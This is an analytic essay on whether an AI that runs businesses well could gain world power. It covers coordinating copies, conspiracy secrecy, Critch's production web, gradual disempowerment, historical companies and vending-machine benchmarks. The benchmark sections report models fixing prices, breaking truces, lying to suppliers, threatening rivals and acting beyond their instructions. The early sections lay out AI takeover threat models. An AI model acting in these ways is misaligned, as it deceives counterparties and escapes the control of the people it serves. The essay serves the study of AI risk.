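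Patel uses Google as his example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about the company from meetings and filtered reports, and cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself. An AI version of Pichai could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, and a central AI could then absorb what every copy had learned from customers and engineers. Google might also find it worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI's decisions, because one good decision could earn billions.

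Patel also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies do not clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen answered that companies are made of people, whom nobody can copy. But a successful AI company could copy its entire staff into a new industry.

Grace conceded that AI systems would probably absorb shared knowledge better than people do. Patel explains that people take years to teach one another what they know, whereas AI systems could pass on knowledge almost at once.

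Patel doubts that one such company would inevitably absorb the whole economy. A company needs profits and losses as an outside test of its internal plans, and a very large company may drift away from what its customers want. This concern applies even more to a takeover, which has no regular accounts to reveal mistakes. If the shipping AI misjudged how soldiers respond to contradictory orders, ten thousand copies would probably make the same mistake, and sharing what they knew would not correct it.

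The owners of such a company would have less control over it. Patel notes that AI managers would know everything about the business while shareholders would know as little as they do now. A human middle manager can also refuse an unlawful order or report it to the police. If the shipping line replaced its managers with copies of its AI, it might save a lot of money but would lose many of the people who could warn the board.

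### Options that people cannot list

So far the argument has used only abilities that people already understand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more intelligent than humans would probably win by some means that nobody had thought of. They compare humanity to an Aztec soldier who sees a large ship approaching. The men aboard have guns that can kill people at a distance, but the soldier could not guess that such weapons exist.

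Yudkowsky and Soares expect most surprises to come from the areas people understand least. They think physics may hold no great new weapon that an AI could build with social media followers and hired workers. They consider biology and the human brain more likely sources, because scientists can't yet predict much of what happens in either. They leave open whether an AI could make someone remember an instruction that their boss never gave.

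Yudkowsky and Soares support the argument with feats that once sounded impossible. Security researchers recovered a secret key from a Samsung phone by filming a power light on equipment connected to it, because the light's brightness varied slightly with the phone's calculations. The phone had to keep using the key for about an hour while they filmed. In a scenario published in 2008, Yudkowsky supposed that a superintelligence could predict how some carefully chosen proteins fold. Critics replied that this might be impossible, or might take a very long series of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares report that AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, can now predict almost all the protein shapes found in living things.

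An essay on LessWrong, *AI can win a conflict against us*, makes a similar comparison with chess, where an amateur can't predict a grandmaster's exact moves but can predict who will win. The essay adds that humans would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even with equal numbers, although chimpanzees are stronger. Ernest Davis had already questioned this kind of reasoning in the review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. He wrote that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power, and asked whether a superintelligent machine might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse.

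These examples are a good reason to distrust any supposedly complete list of an AI's options, but weaker evidence that a particular AI would find a new option and win with it. People can confidently predict that a grandmaster will win because grandmasters have already won hundreds of games, whereas no AI has a record of takeovers. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment, so its success also shows how much an AI can depend on people's measurements. The Spanish had thousands of indigenous allies as well as guns when they conquered the Aztecs. According to a Lawfare review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave questions unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed.

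Yudkowsky and Soares are also writing about an AI vastly more intelligent than any human. The shipping AI has only shown that it can manage a company better than the best human executives, and its business record alone is not enough to determine how large an advantage in intelligence that takes. An enormous advantage might well let it find options that its opponents had missed, but if a modest one is enough, little can be concluded from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about what the AI could do.

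### Whether the copies would cooperate

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems would coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason". His argument from numbers fails if the systems work against one another. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, summarises Bostrom's view that copied minds would cooperate easily because they could share goals and memories. Copies that respond alike to the same situation could also predict one another's choices without exchanging messages.

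But identical minds can have conflicting aims. A thousand identical people who each want to be king will fight, though they could work together if they all wanted the same person to be king. Similarly, two copies of the shipping AI running rival lines would compete if each wanted its own company to win, but they could conspire if both wanted AI to govern the world. Which of these they want depends on their training and instructions.

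A conspiracy must also stay secret. If each of *n* copies has a probability *q* of revealing the plot, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody reveals it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a plot, a plot among 700 copies has about an even chance of staying secret. Among 10,000 copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. These numbers are invented, and copies of one AI may not decide independently. If they all reason alike, the plot may stay secret no matter how many join. This similarity could also help investigators, because a developer that found the plan in one copy would know what to look for in the others.

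AI systems that work for rival owners might also have reasons to betray one another, and models have broken agreements with each other in simulated businesses.

Barak and Edelman expected defenders to have their own AI systems, but Karnofsky answers that this would not help if those systems sided with the attackers. He compares such systems to people before a revolution, who may keep quiet for years and start fighting once they see a chance to win together. His answer is most plausible when both sides use the same model. A navy that bought its monitoring AI from the shipping line's supplier might be using one copy to watch another. An AI from a different developer would be less likely to share the shipping AI's goals, though they might still have some in common if their developers used similar data and methods.

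## The view that companies run by AI could gain power without seizing it

Supporters of the third view think companies run by AI could gain control by selling people what they want, and that governments might come to depend on those companies before anyone saw a reason to stop them. An AI that stuck to business would keep the help of courts and banks, which it would lose if it tried to seize power. Supporters therefore see no need for the shipping AI's skill to carry over to anything else.

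### How fast one company could grow

In the simplest version, a single company outgrows everyone else. A company's *value added* is its sales minus what it buys from other companies, and the value added of all producers makes up the world's output. That output is about $110 trillion a year and grows by about 3 per cent annually. Suppose the shipping line has expanded until its value added is $100 billion, or one part in 1,100. If it then grows at a yearly rate *g*, its share of world output after *t* years is

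(1 ÷ 1,100) × ((1 + *g*) ÷ 1.03)^*t*

The share reaches one half when the second factor reaches 550.

| Yearly growth of the company | Years until it produces half of world output |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 96 |
| 20 per cent | 41 |
| 50 per cent | 17 |
| Tenfold | 2.8 |

At 50 per cent a year, the company would end up about 900 times its starting size. The formula is not evidence that any company could grow so fast for so long, and there are several reasons to doubt that one could.

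The shipping line would soon run out of freight. Container shipping accounts for well under 1 per cent of world output, so to keep growing the line would have to succeed in hundreds of other industries. Success can also shrink an industry's share of the economy by making its products cheap. Farmers in rich countries grow far more food than they did two centuries ago, but farming now makes up only a few per cent of output there. Rivals would copy the line's methods or hire the same AI from the same supplier, and competition authorities could block its mergers or break it up. The line would also need ships, land, electricity and computer chips, and buying them would raise their prices. Tenfold growth would run into these supply limits within months, because shipyards could not build ten times as many ships in a year, however well the AI planned.

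### The production web

Some of these obstacles would hold back one company but not AI-run companies as a group. If every rival copied the shipping line's AI, the line would lose its lead, but AI would be running the whole industry. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a fictional story about where this could lead and calls the resulting group of companies the *production web*.

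In the story, software firms first sell management assistants, which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so the rest have to follow. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they begin trading with one another in materials, property, construction and electricity. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Eventually these companies can supply all their own needs, and within a few years most of them replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

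Governments then lose track of what the companies are doing. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which pay one another in digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. In another version, the banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports on spending. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either do the same or fall behind. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving human interests, the factories are well defended and people rely on the companies for basic needs. Shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

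Nearly every early step in this scenario is legal and profitable for whoever takes it. A company may buy better software, retire its staff on pensions and prefer suppliers that answer quickly. Critch expects competition law to be of little use, because American courts judge a company's conduct largely by whether it harms consumers, and these companies sell plentiful goods at very low prices.

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that would continue whichever company took each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if the shipping line's board dismissed its AI, a rival with a similar AI would carry its freight instead. He concludes that making one AI safe, or shutting it down, might not be enough, and that it could be easier to reduce the pressure on all companies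 to compete this way.

In a faster version, software that makes deals on its own spreads through the economy in a few months. It leaks true but damaging information about companies that refuse to deal with it, and by the end of the first year it is building 100,000 free homes a day. However, this version involves some force. When the software negotiates the end of nuclear weapons, armed drones visit some national leaders to pressure them to agree.

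A reviewer of Critch's story doubted that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Italian governments, for example, kept the national airline Alitalia flying through almost two decades of losses. Such protection could slow the production web considerably, but a government would find it much harder to afford if human-run companies were losing money in every industry at once.

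Other readers asked why companies would maximise production if their AI did what shareholders wanted, since shareholders want to stay alive as well as make profits. In Critch's story, the companies' real goals are whatever their early training happened to produce, and nobody can read those goals directly. The story therefore depends on faulty AI goals as well as competition, although in the slower versions no AI has to plan a takeover.

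### How governments could come to depend on AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each AI carried out its instructions. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because these systems can't function without people. Companies have to pay workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people this influence over what the economy produces.

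Companies would have several reasons to let that happen. A shipping line that had people check every decision would lose business to one that let its AI act at once. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay contributions for each worker, but few comparable rules apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies stop training people for work they expect AI to do. This could make the change hard to reverse. If the shipping line trained no human freight planners for fifteen years, its board might keep the legal right to dismiss the AI but have nobody to replace it.

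Governments would come to depend on AI in a similar way. They now need citizens to pay taxes, staff ministries and serve in the army, which gives citizens some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs less from its people. Governments competing with foreign rivals would also want AI in their ministries and armed forces. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, so rulers have to keep enough of them loyal. Automated forces might not refuse, and could detect a protest before it grew.

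Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing the AI companies to pay every citizen an income, as a remedy, would move the problem from the economy to the government, because citizens would rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

People might live very comfortably under such a government while deciding less and less. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. The comparison with oil states supports the relative form better than the absolute one. Many oil-rich governments give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is also limited because the rulers whom oil has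 made independent of their citizens are still human.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts treat people mostly as onlookers. He points out that English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments. The European Union might soften job losses with its social protections, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI companies directly.

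The history of machine-breaking is weak evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, and he expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues would add that automated police could stop a revolt that human police might have joined. A stronger objection is that countries differ. A few large states that kept their own armies, factories and trained staff could stop AI from gaining world power even if other states had become dependent on it.

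### Who would own the companies

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not make clear why AI systems would end up with the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would lose their wages but that some would still own the companies and, as Grace also expected, receive the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax away more than half of whatever remained. Competition alone would not take the profits from the owners, because an owner can let an AI make every business decision and still keep the profits.

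On this argument, a small number of people would probably become extremely powerful. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what people intend, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by AI with bad goals. The few dozen people in charge of leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to cooperate if the answer was yes.

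The notes also describe a more gradual way things might go wrong. About twenty leading AI companies compete across several regions, and people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. They also come to accept AI pursuing some aims of its own. A few careful investors keep their shares, but they own a shrinking part of the economy. This scenario again requires AI with somewhat faulty goals, and it also requires most people to stop caring about the faults.

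The law currently gives human owners a strong position. Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are registered, requires every company director to be human. British law requires at least one human director. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood, and courts elsewhere have generally treated AI as property or as a tool. The shipping AI therefore can't own anything in its own name.

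There may be ways round these rules. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then give up their membership, leaving the company with no human owner. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. Since 2021 Wyoming has also registered companies that software partly manages, although these still have members. More simply, and without any loophole, a human owner could hold the shares and approve whatever the AI proposed, perhaps in return for a comfortable income.

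Defenders of the gradual view reply that formal ownership may not give owners control. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but he cannot decide how the government spends it. Shareholders might likewise receive dividends from companies they could not understand or direct, and their property would be safe only as long as governments protected it. But English kings lost their powers through conflict. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I, and James II fled after an invasion that many of his subjects supported. If owners of AI companies defended their rights as fiercely, their loss of control would look much more like an open struggle than a gradual change.

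Another proposed safeguard is to give everyone an AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that this would help only a little, because states and companies also pursue goals of their own. A shareholder's AI could explain what the shipping line was doing, but it would still need enough votes, or a court willing to intervene, to change what the company did.

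### Why existing corporations have not taken control

Large corporations already do things that no individual could, and their goals differ from those of most people. Grace rewrote the usual argument for existential risk from AI with "corporation" in place of "AI" and found that it still seemed to work. She thinks this shows a gap in the argument, because corporations cause serious problems but few people consider them a threat to human existence. If corporations differ from AI in a relevant way, such as by consisting of people or by lacking intelligence or a consistent goal, she says the argument about AI has to include that difference.

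The usual reply is that human staff limit what a corporation can do. A rocket company can hire experts in engines, aerodynamics and electronics, and so covers more fields than any one engineer could. Hiring more people helps much less with work that can't be divided, such as thinking of a good strategy. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If everyone thinks independently, the best of ten ideas will score about 131 on average, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff therefore adds less than the one before. The company also benefits from the best idea only if its managers recognise it.

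Corporations are also slow. They can do a lot of work in a month, but a decision that needs several meetings can't take effect in a second, so governments often have time to respond. A company that replaced its staff with AI would no longer have these limits, or employees who might refuse an unlawful order.

Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring while thousands of people work at the shipping line than after the AI has replaced them. Even then, customers could go elsewhere and courts could seize the ships. The people inside companies are only part of the reason corporations have not taken control, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires these outside limits to weaken.

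### Whether governments could still step in

The English East India Company is the best-known case of a company that became a government. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave it a charter with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mainly bought and sold goods from fortified ports. As the Mughal Empire weakened, the company formed alliances with its local opponents, and in 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal with the help of one of his commanders and powerful local bankers. In 1764 its army defeated the Mughal emperor's forces, and the next year he granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for more soldiers, most of them Indian, and Indian bankers lent it money to cover its costs. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men.

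Skill in trade cannot explain most of this. By 1772 the company was nearly bankrupt despite its new tax revenue, and the next year the British government lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise how it ruled. Parliament put a government board in charge of its Indian policy in 1784, ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and stopped it trading altogether from 1833. After many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army.

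The case shows that a company can come to govern millions of people, but the company did so by force, so the case gives little support to the idea of gaining power through trade alone. The company also never escaped the control of the state that had chartered it, even though some members of Parliament had grown rich in its service. But the British government took 85 years to go from supervising the company to replacing it. People in Bengal had no effective way to remove their rulers, and the company went on collecting taxes during the famine of 1770, which killed a large part of the population.

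Russia dealt with the oil company Yukos much faster. In 2003 its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in Russia and gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him in October. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos, and in December 2004 the state auctioned off the company's main oilfields. An unknown firm won, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders about $50 billion, but by then the company no longer existed.

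Great wealth did not protect Khodorkovsky from a government that controlled the police and courts and was willing to misuse them. The government also benefited because the engineers stayed at work, which kept the oilfields producing under new management. If an AI ran the oilfields and no person or other AI could operate them, seizing them might cut off the government's income. Khodorkovsky had also given the government a reason to act by supporting its opponents, while an AI that paid its taxes and stayed out of politics might never do so.

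The shipping AI could gain power through business alone only if its human owners lost practical control over how it used the proceeds. Otherwise the owners would hold the power and could dismiss the AI if it disobeyed. The AI would also need a secure way to keep using its assets, either through a change in the law or through people who owned them on its behalf. Finally, governments would have to become unable or unwilling to replace it, in enough countries that no coalition could reverse the result.

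Even if all this happened, no AI would necessarily hold world power. A hundred competing AI companies could leave people with no real influence even though no company controlled the outcome. People could lose control in this way even if the shipping AI had no skill outside business and no wish to rule.

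## How well AI runs businesses, and whether the skill carries over

No AI has yet run a shipping line, and the public evidence comes from much smaller businesses, mostly simulated vending machines and a few real shops. AI has improved quickly at running these. It is harder to find out whether the same systems would do well in contests without courts or contracts. The evidence on that comes from benchmarks, strategy games and the careers of business people who went into politics.

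### A simulated vending machine

The most widely quoted test of AI in business is *Vending-Bench 2*, created by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies businesses run by AI. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. The model must pay $2 a day for the site, and its run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The leaderboard ranks models by their final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

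Each run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so a model can fail just by losing track of what it is doing. Models often did this in the first version of the test, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described in *Vending-Bench* (2025). In one run, a model treated the $2 daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

Scores have nearly tripled in about ten months.

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
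|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Google | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | $15,515 |

Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that Opus 5 earned its $11,182 running a vending machine alone. Some news reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and one in Vending Times (2026), wrongly attributed the figure to a different test, in which several models compete.

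As far as anyone can tell, none of these models is superhuman even at running a vending machine. Andon roughly estimates that a good player could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. The leading score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach that level. But a linear projection is unreliable over so long a period, and Astra's score was $4,333 above the record Opus 5 set about six weeks earlier, a much faster rise than $822 a month.

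No experienced executive has set a standard for the models to beat, either. One volunteer with no experience of the simulation played the first version for about five hours and finished with $844, well below the $2,218 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged. That volunteer's score is a very low bar, and AI passed it in early 2025, when models were still making errors such as writing to the FBI.

AI management is already cheap. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a year of decisions cost about $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol, a less expensive OpenAI model, earned $14,428. If such systems became good at running larger companies, their owners could afford to run many copies.

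### Rivals, truces and refunds

In the competitive version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another. In July 2026 the contestants were Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, they knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. They could complain to a management address, but management never stepped in.

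GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price-fixing agreement, a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottle of water that cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 as well. Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified for undercutting.

Opus 5 soon behaved worse than Sol. TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its games, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 once recognised that fixing prices could violate American competition law, but later made similar proposals anyway. It also invented rival quotes to bargain suppliers down. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still came first. TechFeed puts the average balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

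Opus 5 also went into wholesaling without being asked. It offered its rivals discounted stock if they charged the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. Inc. Russia adds that Opus 5 planned to install a second machine, although its instructions gave it only one. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock.

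The wholesaling matters more to the question of takeover than the unpaid refunds do, because making others depend on your supplies is a source of power in politics as well as in trade. The wholesaling also shows that a model can notice an opportunity outside its assigned job and use it to pressure competitors. But Opus 5 finished second, so the pressure did not gain it control of even a three-machine market.

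The broken truces are also evidence of a weakness, since no court would enforce an AI's bargains in a takeover. The July contestants could negotiate an agreement within a few emails, but repeatedly failed to maintain one. Human cartels can't rely on courts either, yet some last for years because their members watch one another and punish cheating. An AI attempting a takeover would benefit from being able to hold a group together this way, but the contestants showed little sign of that skill in these games.

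### Whether dishonesty helped

Some models have earned more by behaving better. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, never lied. GPT-5.5, which quoted real prices when it bargained, beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena in April 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised the result, and Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) repeated his description of GPT-5.5's tactics as clean.

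Other models show the opposite pattern. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and earned less. Claude Opus 5.5 considered joining a cartel about thirty times and refused each time, and it made $9,235, $1,947 less than Opus 5. It still lied to suppliers. In one run, it understated the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% when it quoted them to a new supplier. In another, a supplier matched an offer that Opus 5.5 had made up.

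GPT-6 Sol, which earned almost as much as Astra, was the first GPT model that the company had caught lying to suppliers. Honesty and profit are not consistently related across these models. Lying to a supplier can save money on a crate of soft drinks, but sourcing, pricing and keeping the machine full seem to matter more to profit.

### What a simulation can show

The models knew that Vending-Bench was a simulation and were told that only the final balance would count. Their behavior there may not show how they would act in a real business, just as a person who bluffs at poker may not be dishonest at work. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard their findings as observations, not as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Petersson still thinks people should take the findings seriously, because humans can usually tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that current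 models reliably can.

A few days before the July results appeared, Anthropic described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both that description and the July results could be accurate, because a model may be truthful in ordinary conversations but lie when it has a profit target and management that never acts. TechRepublic mentions a separate study in which a plain instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. How a model behaves in one setting is therefore a weak guide to how it will behave in another, so its conduct in a market is weak evidence of how it would act in a coup.

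Simulations are better evidence of ability, because a model cannot negotiate low prices by accident for a whole year. But the model may partly be good at dealing with the simulator. In Vending-Bench, software determines how customers respond to prices and plays the suppliers. A real wholesaler might call the previous distributor and discover that Opus 5.5 had made up that distributor's prices.

### Real shops

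In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Claudius could set prices, look for suppliers and message customers, and it paid Andon's staff to restock the shelves. The shop lost money. Claudius did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For about a day, it also claimed to be human and said it would deliver orders in person.

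A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Newer models ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London, and few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to better software and stricter procedures, such as making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to impose discipline, helped less. It approved most of the requests for discounts and refunds it received. Claudius also nearly signed a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

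Wall Street Journal reporters put a similar kiosk in their newsroom under more pressure. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000 and went broke after the reporters talked the AI running it into giving goods away. The AI also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. When a second AI, acting as chief executive, tried to restore order, one reporter produced a forged document in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's powers, and both AIs accepted it.

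That forgery is better evidence than the losses of how ready the AI systems were for a power struggle. They lost their authority over the kiosk when somebody merely claimed to have revoked it, and they could not tell a real board from an invented one. Newer models would probably do better. But an AI trying to hold on to power against opponents would face forged orders constantly, and a year of serving honest customers would give it little practice at spotting them.

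Andon Labs has since gone beyond vending machines. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI had $100,000 and a three-year lease, and it hired people to staff the shop. Accounts of whether the shop makes a profit conflict. Another of the company's AI managers, Mona, took in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to Distill Intelligence, and lost money on a publicity event. Sales figures are also easier to find than profits for the older vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of over $14,000 from seven machines.

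A clear profit at Andon Market would still be hard to interpret, since some customers come because an AI runs the shop. The hiring is more informative, because people applied for jobs, accepted an AI as their manager and came to work, as the shipping line's crews would. But they worked under employment law, and a company run by humans backed their wages, so their willingness is no evidence that they would obey an AI acting unlawfully.

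### Whether AI abilities rise together

If all of an AI's abilities improved together, we could infer a lot about its other skills from its business record. Researchers check for this pattern by giving many models many tests and measuring how much of the variation in scores a single number for each model can explain. In human test results, psychologists call such a number a *general factor*.

The general factor in language models appears to be large. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) analysed more than 1,200 models and found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of the variance in their scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) put the figure at about 80 per cent. But *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023)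 found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling in 29 models, and concluded that ability was not a single thing.

These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers include. A study that includes both large and tiny models will find a strong general factor, even if the best models differ a good deal in their strengths.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several demanding tests into its Intelligence Index. The company's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives scores for three of the leading models of September 2026: 61 for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. The vending results look quite different from these scores.

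| Model | Intelligence Index | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $5,422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | $15,515 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | $9,619 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest index score of the three models but earned about a third as much as Astra. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they do show that a lead on general tests does not guarantee a lead in business. It looks no safer to infer from a lead in business that a model leads in everything else.

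Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a pattern of this kind in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After general ability, the largest difference between models was that some were good at long tasks with software tools, while others were good at mathematics and interpreting images. Claude models were typical of the first group, hence the title. Running a company and running a conspiracy are both long tasks, so this second factor might link skill at one to skill at the other even where general ability did not.

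The link between business and conflict can be put in a formula. Suppose one general factor explains a share *a* of the variance in business skill and a share *b* of the variance in skill at contests without rules, and the two skills have nothing else in common. The correlation between them is then

√(*a* × *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the correlation is 0.8, and an AI three standard deviations above average in business would be expected to be 2.4 above average in conflict. If *a* stays at 0.8 but *b* is 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.4 and the expected advantage to 1.2 standard deviations. Existing studies give some idea of *a*, since many benchmarks resemble office work. But *b* is almost unknown, because no standard benchmark measures how well an AI fights for power against people trying to stop it.

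A model's score also depends on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory, and 62.7 per cent with the standard software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers warned that their closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Project Vend likewise improved because Claudius got better tools and checklists. A company can write a checklist for quoting prices because it has quoted thousands of them, but nobody has a tested checklist for taking over the world. Some of the skill that the shipping AI shows at work would therefore not carry over, because it depends on the company's procedures.

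### The same business with rivals

The Arena is a small test of whether the skill carries over, because the models run the same kind of machine as they do alone but also have to deal with competitors.

| Arena contest | Who earned more alone | Who won the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7, by $10,937 to $7,524 | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5, by $11,182 to $9,619 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
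| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Sol, by $14,428 to $10,537 | GPT-6 Sol |

In two of the three contests, the model that had earned more when running alone lost to the one that had earned less. There were few games and the July margin was only about $400, so chance could account for some of this. GPT-6 Sol's large lead did carry over. Still, adding just two competitors changed the ranking, and that is a very small step from running a vending business alone towards a struggle for power.

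The Arena also keeps most of the limits on business. Rivals can break their promises without penalty, but they cannot steal from one another's machines, bribe the bank or change how the winner is chosen.

### Diplomacy and war games

In strategy games, players can also attack one another. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI that played 40 games online against people who mostly did not suspect it was a machine. It scored more than twice the average of its opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

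Cicero is weaker evidence than it first seems that AI can win without enforceable agreements. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjorn et al., 2024) found that Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves, and that human players were better at persuading and deceiving. Meta also trained Cicero specifically to play Diplomacy, using tens of thousands of human games, so its success is not evidence about whether skill carries over from business or any other field.

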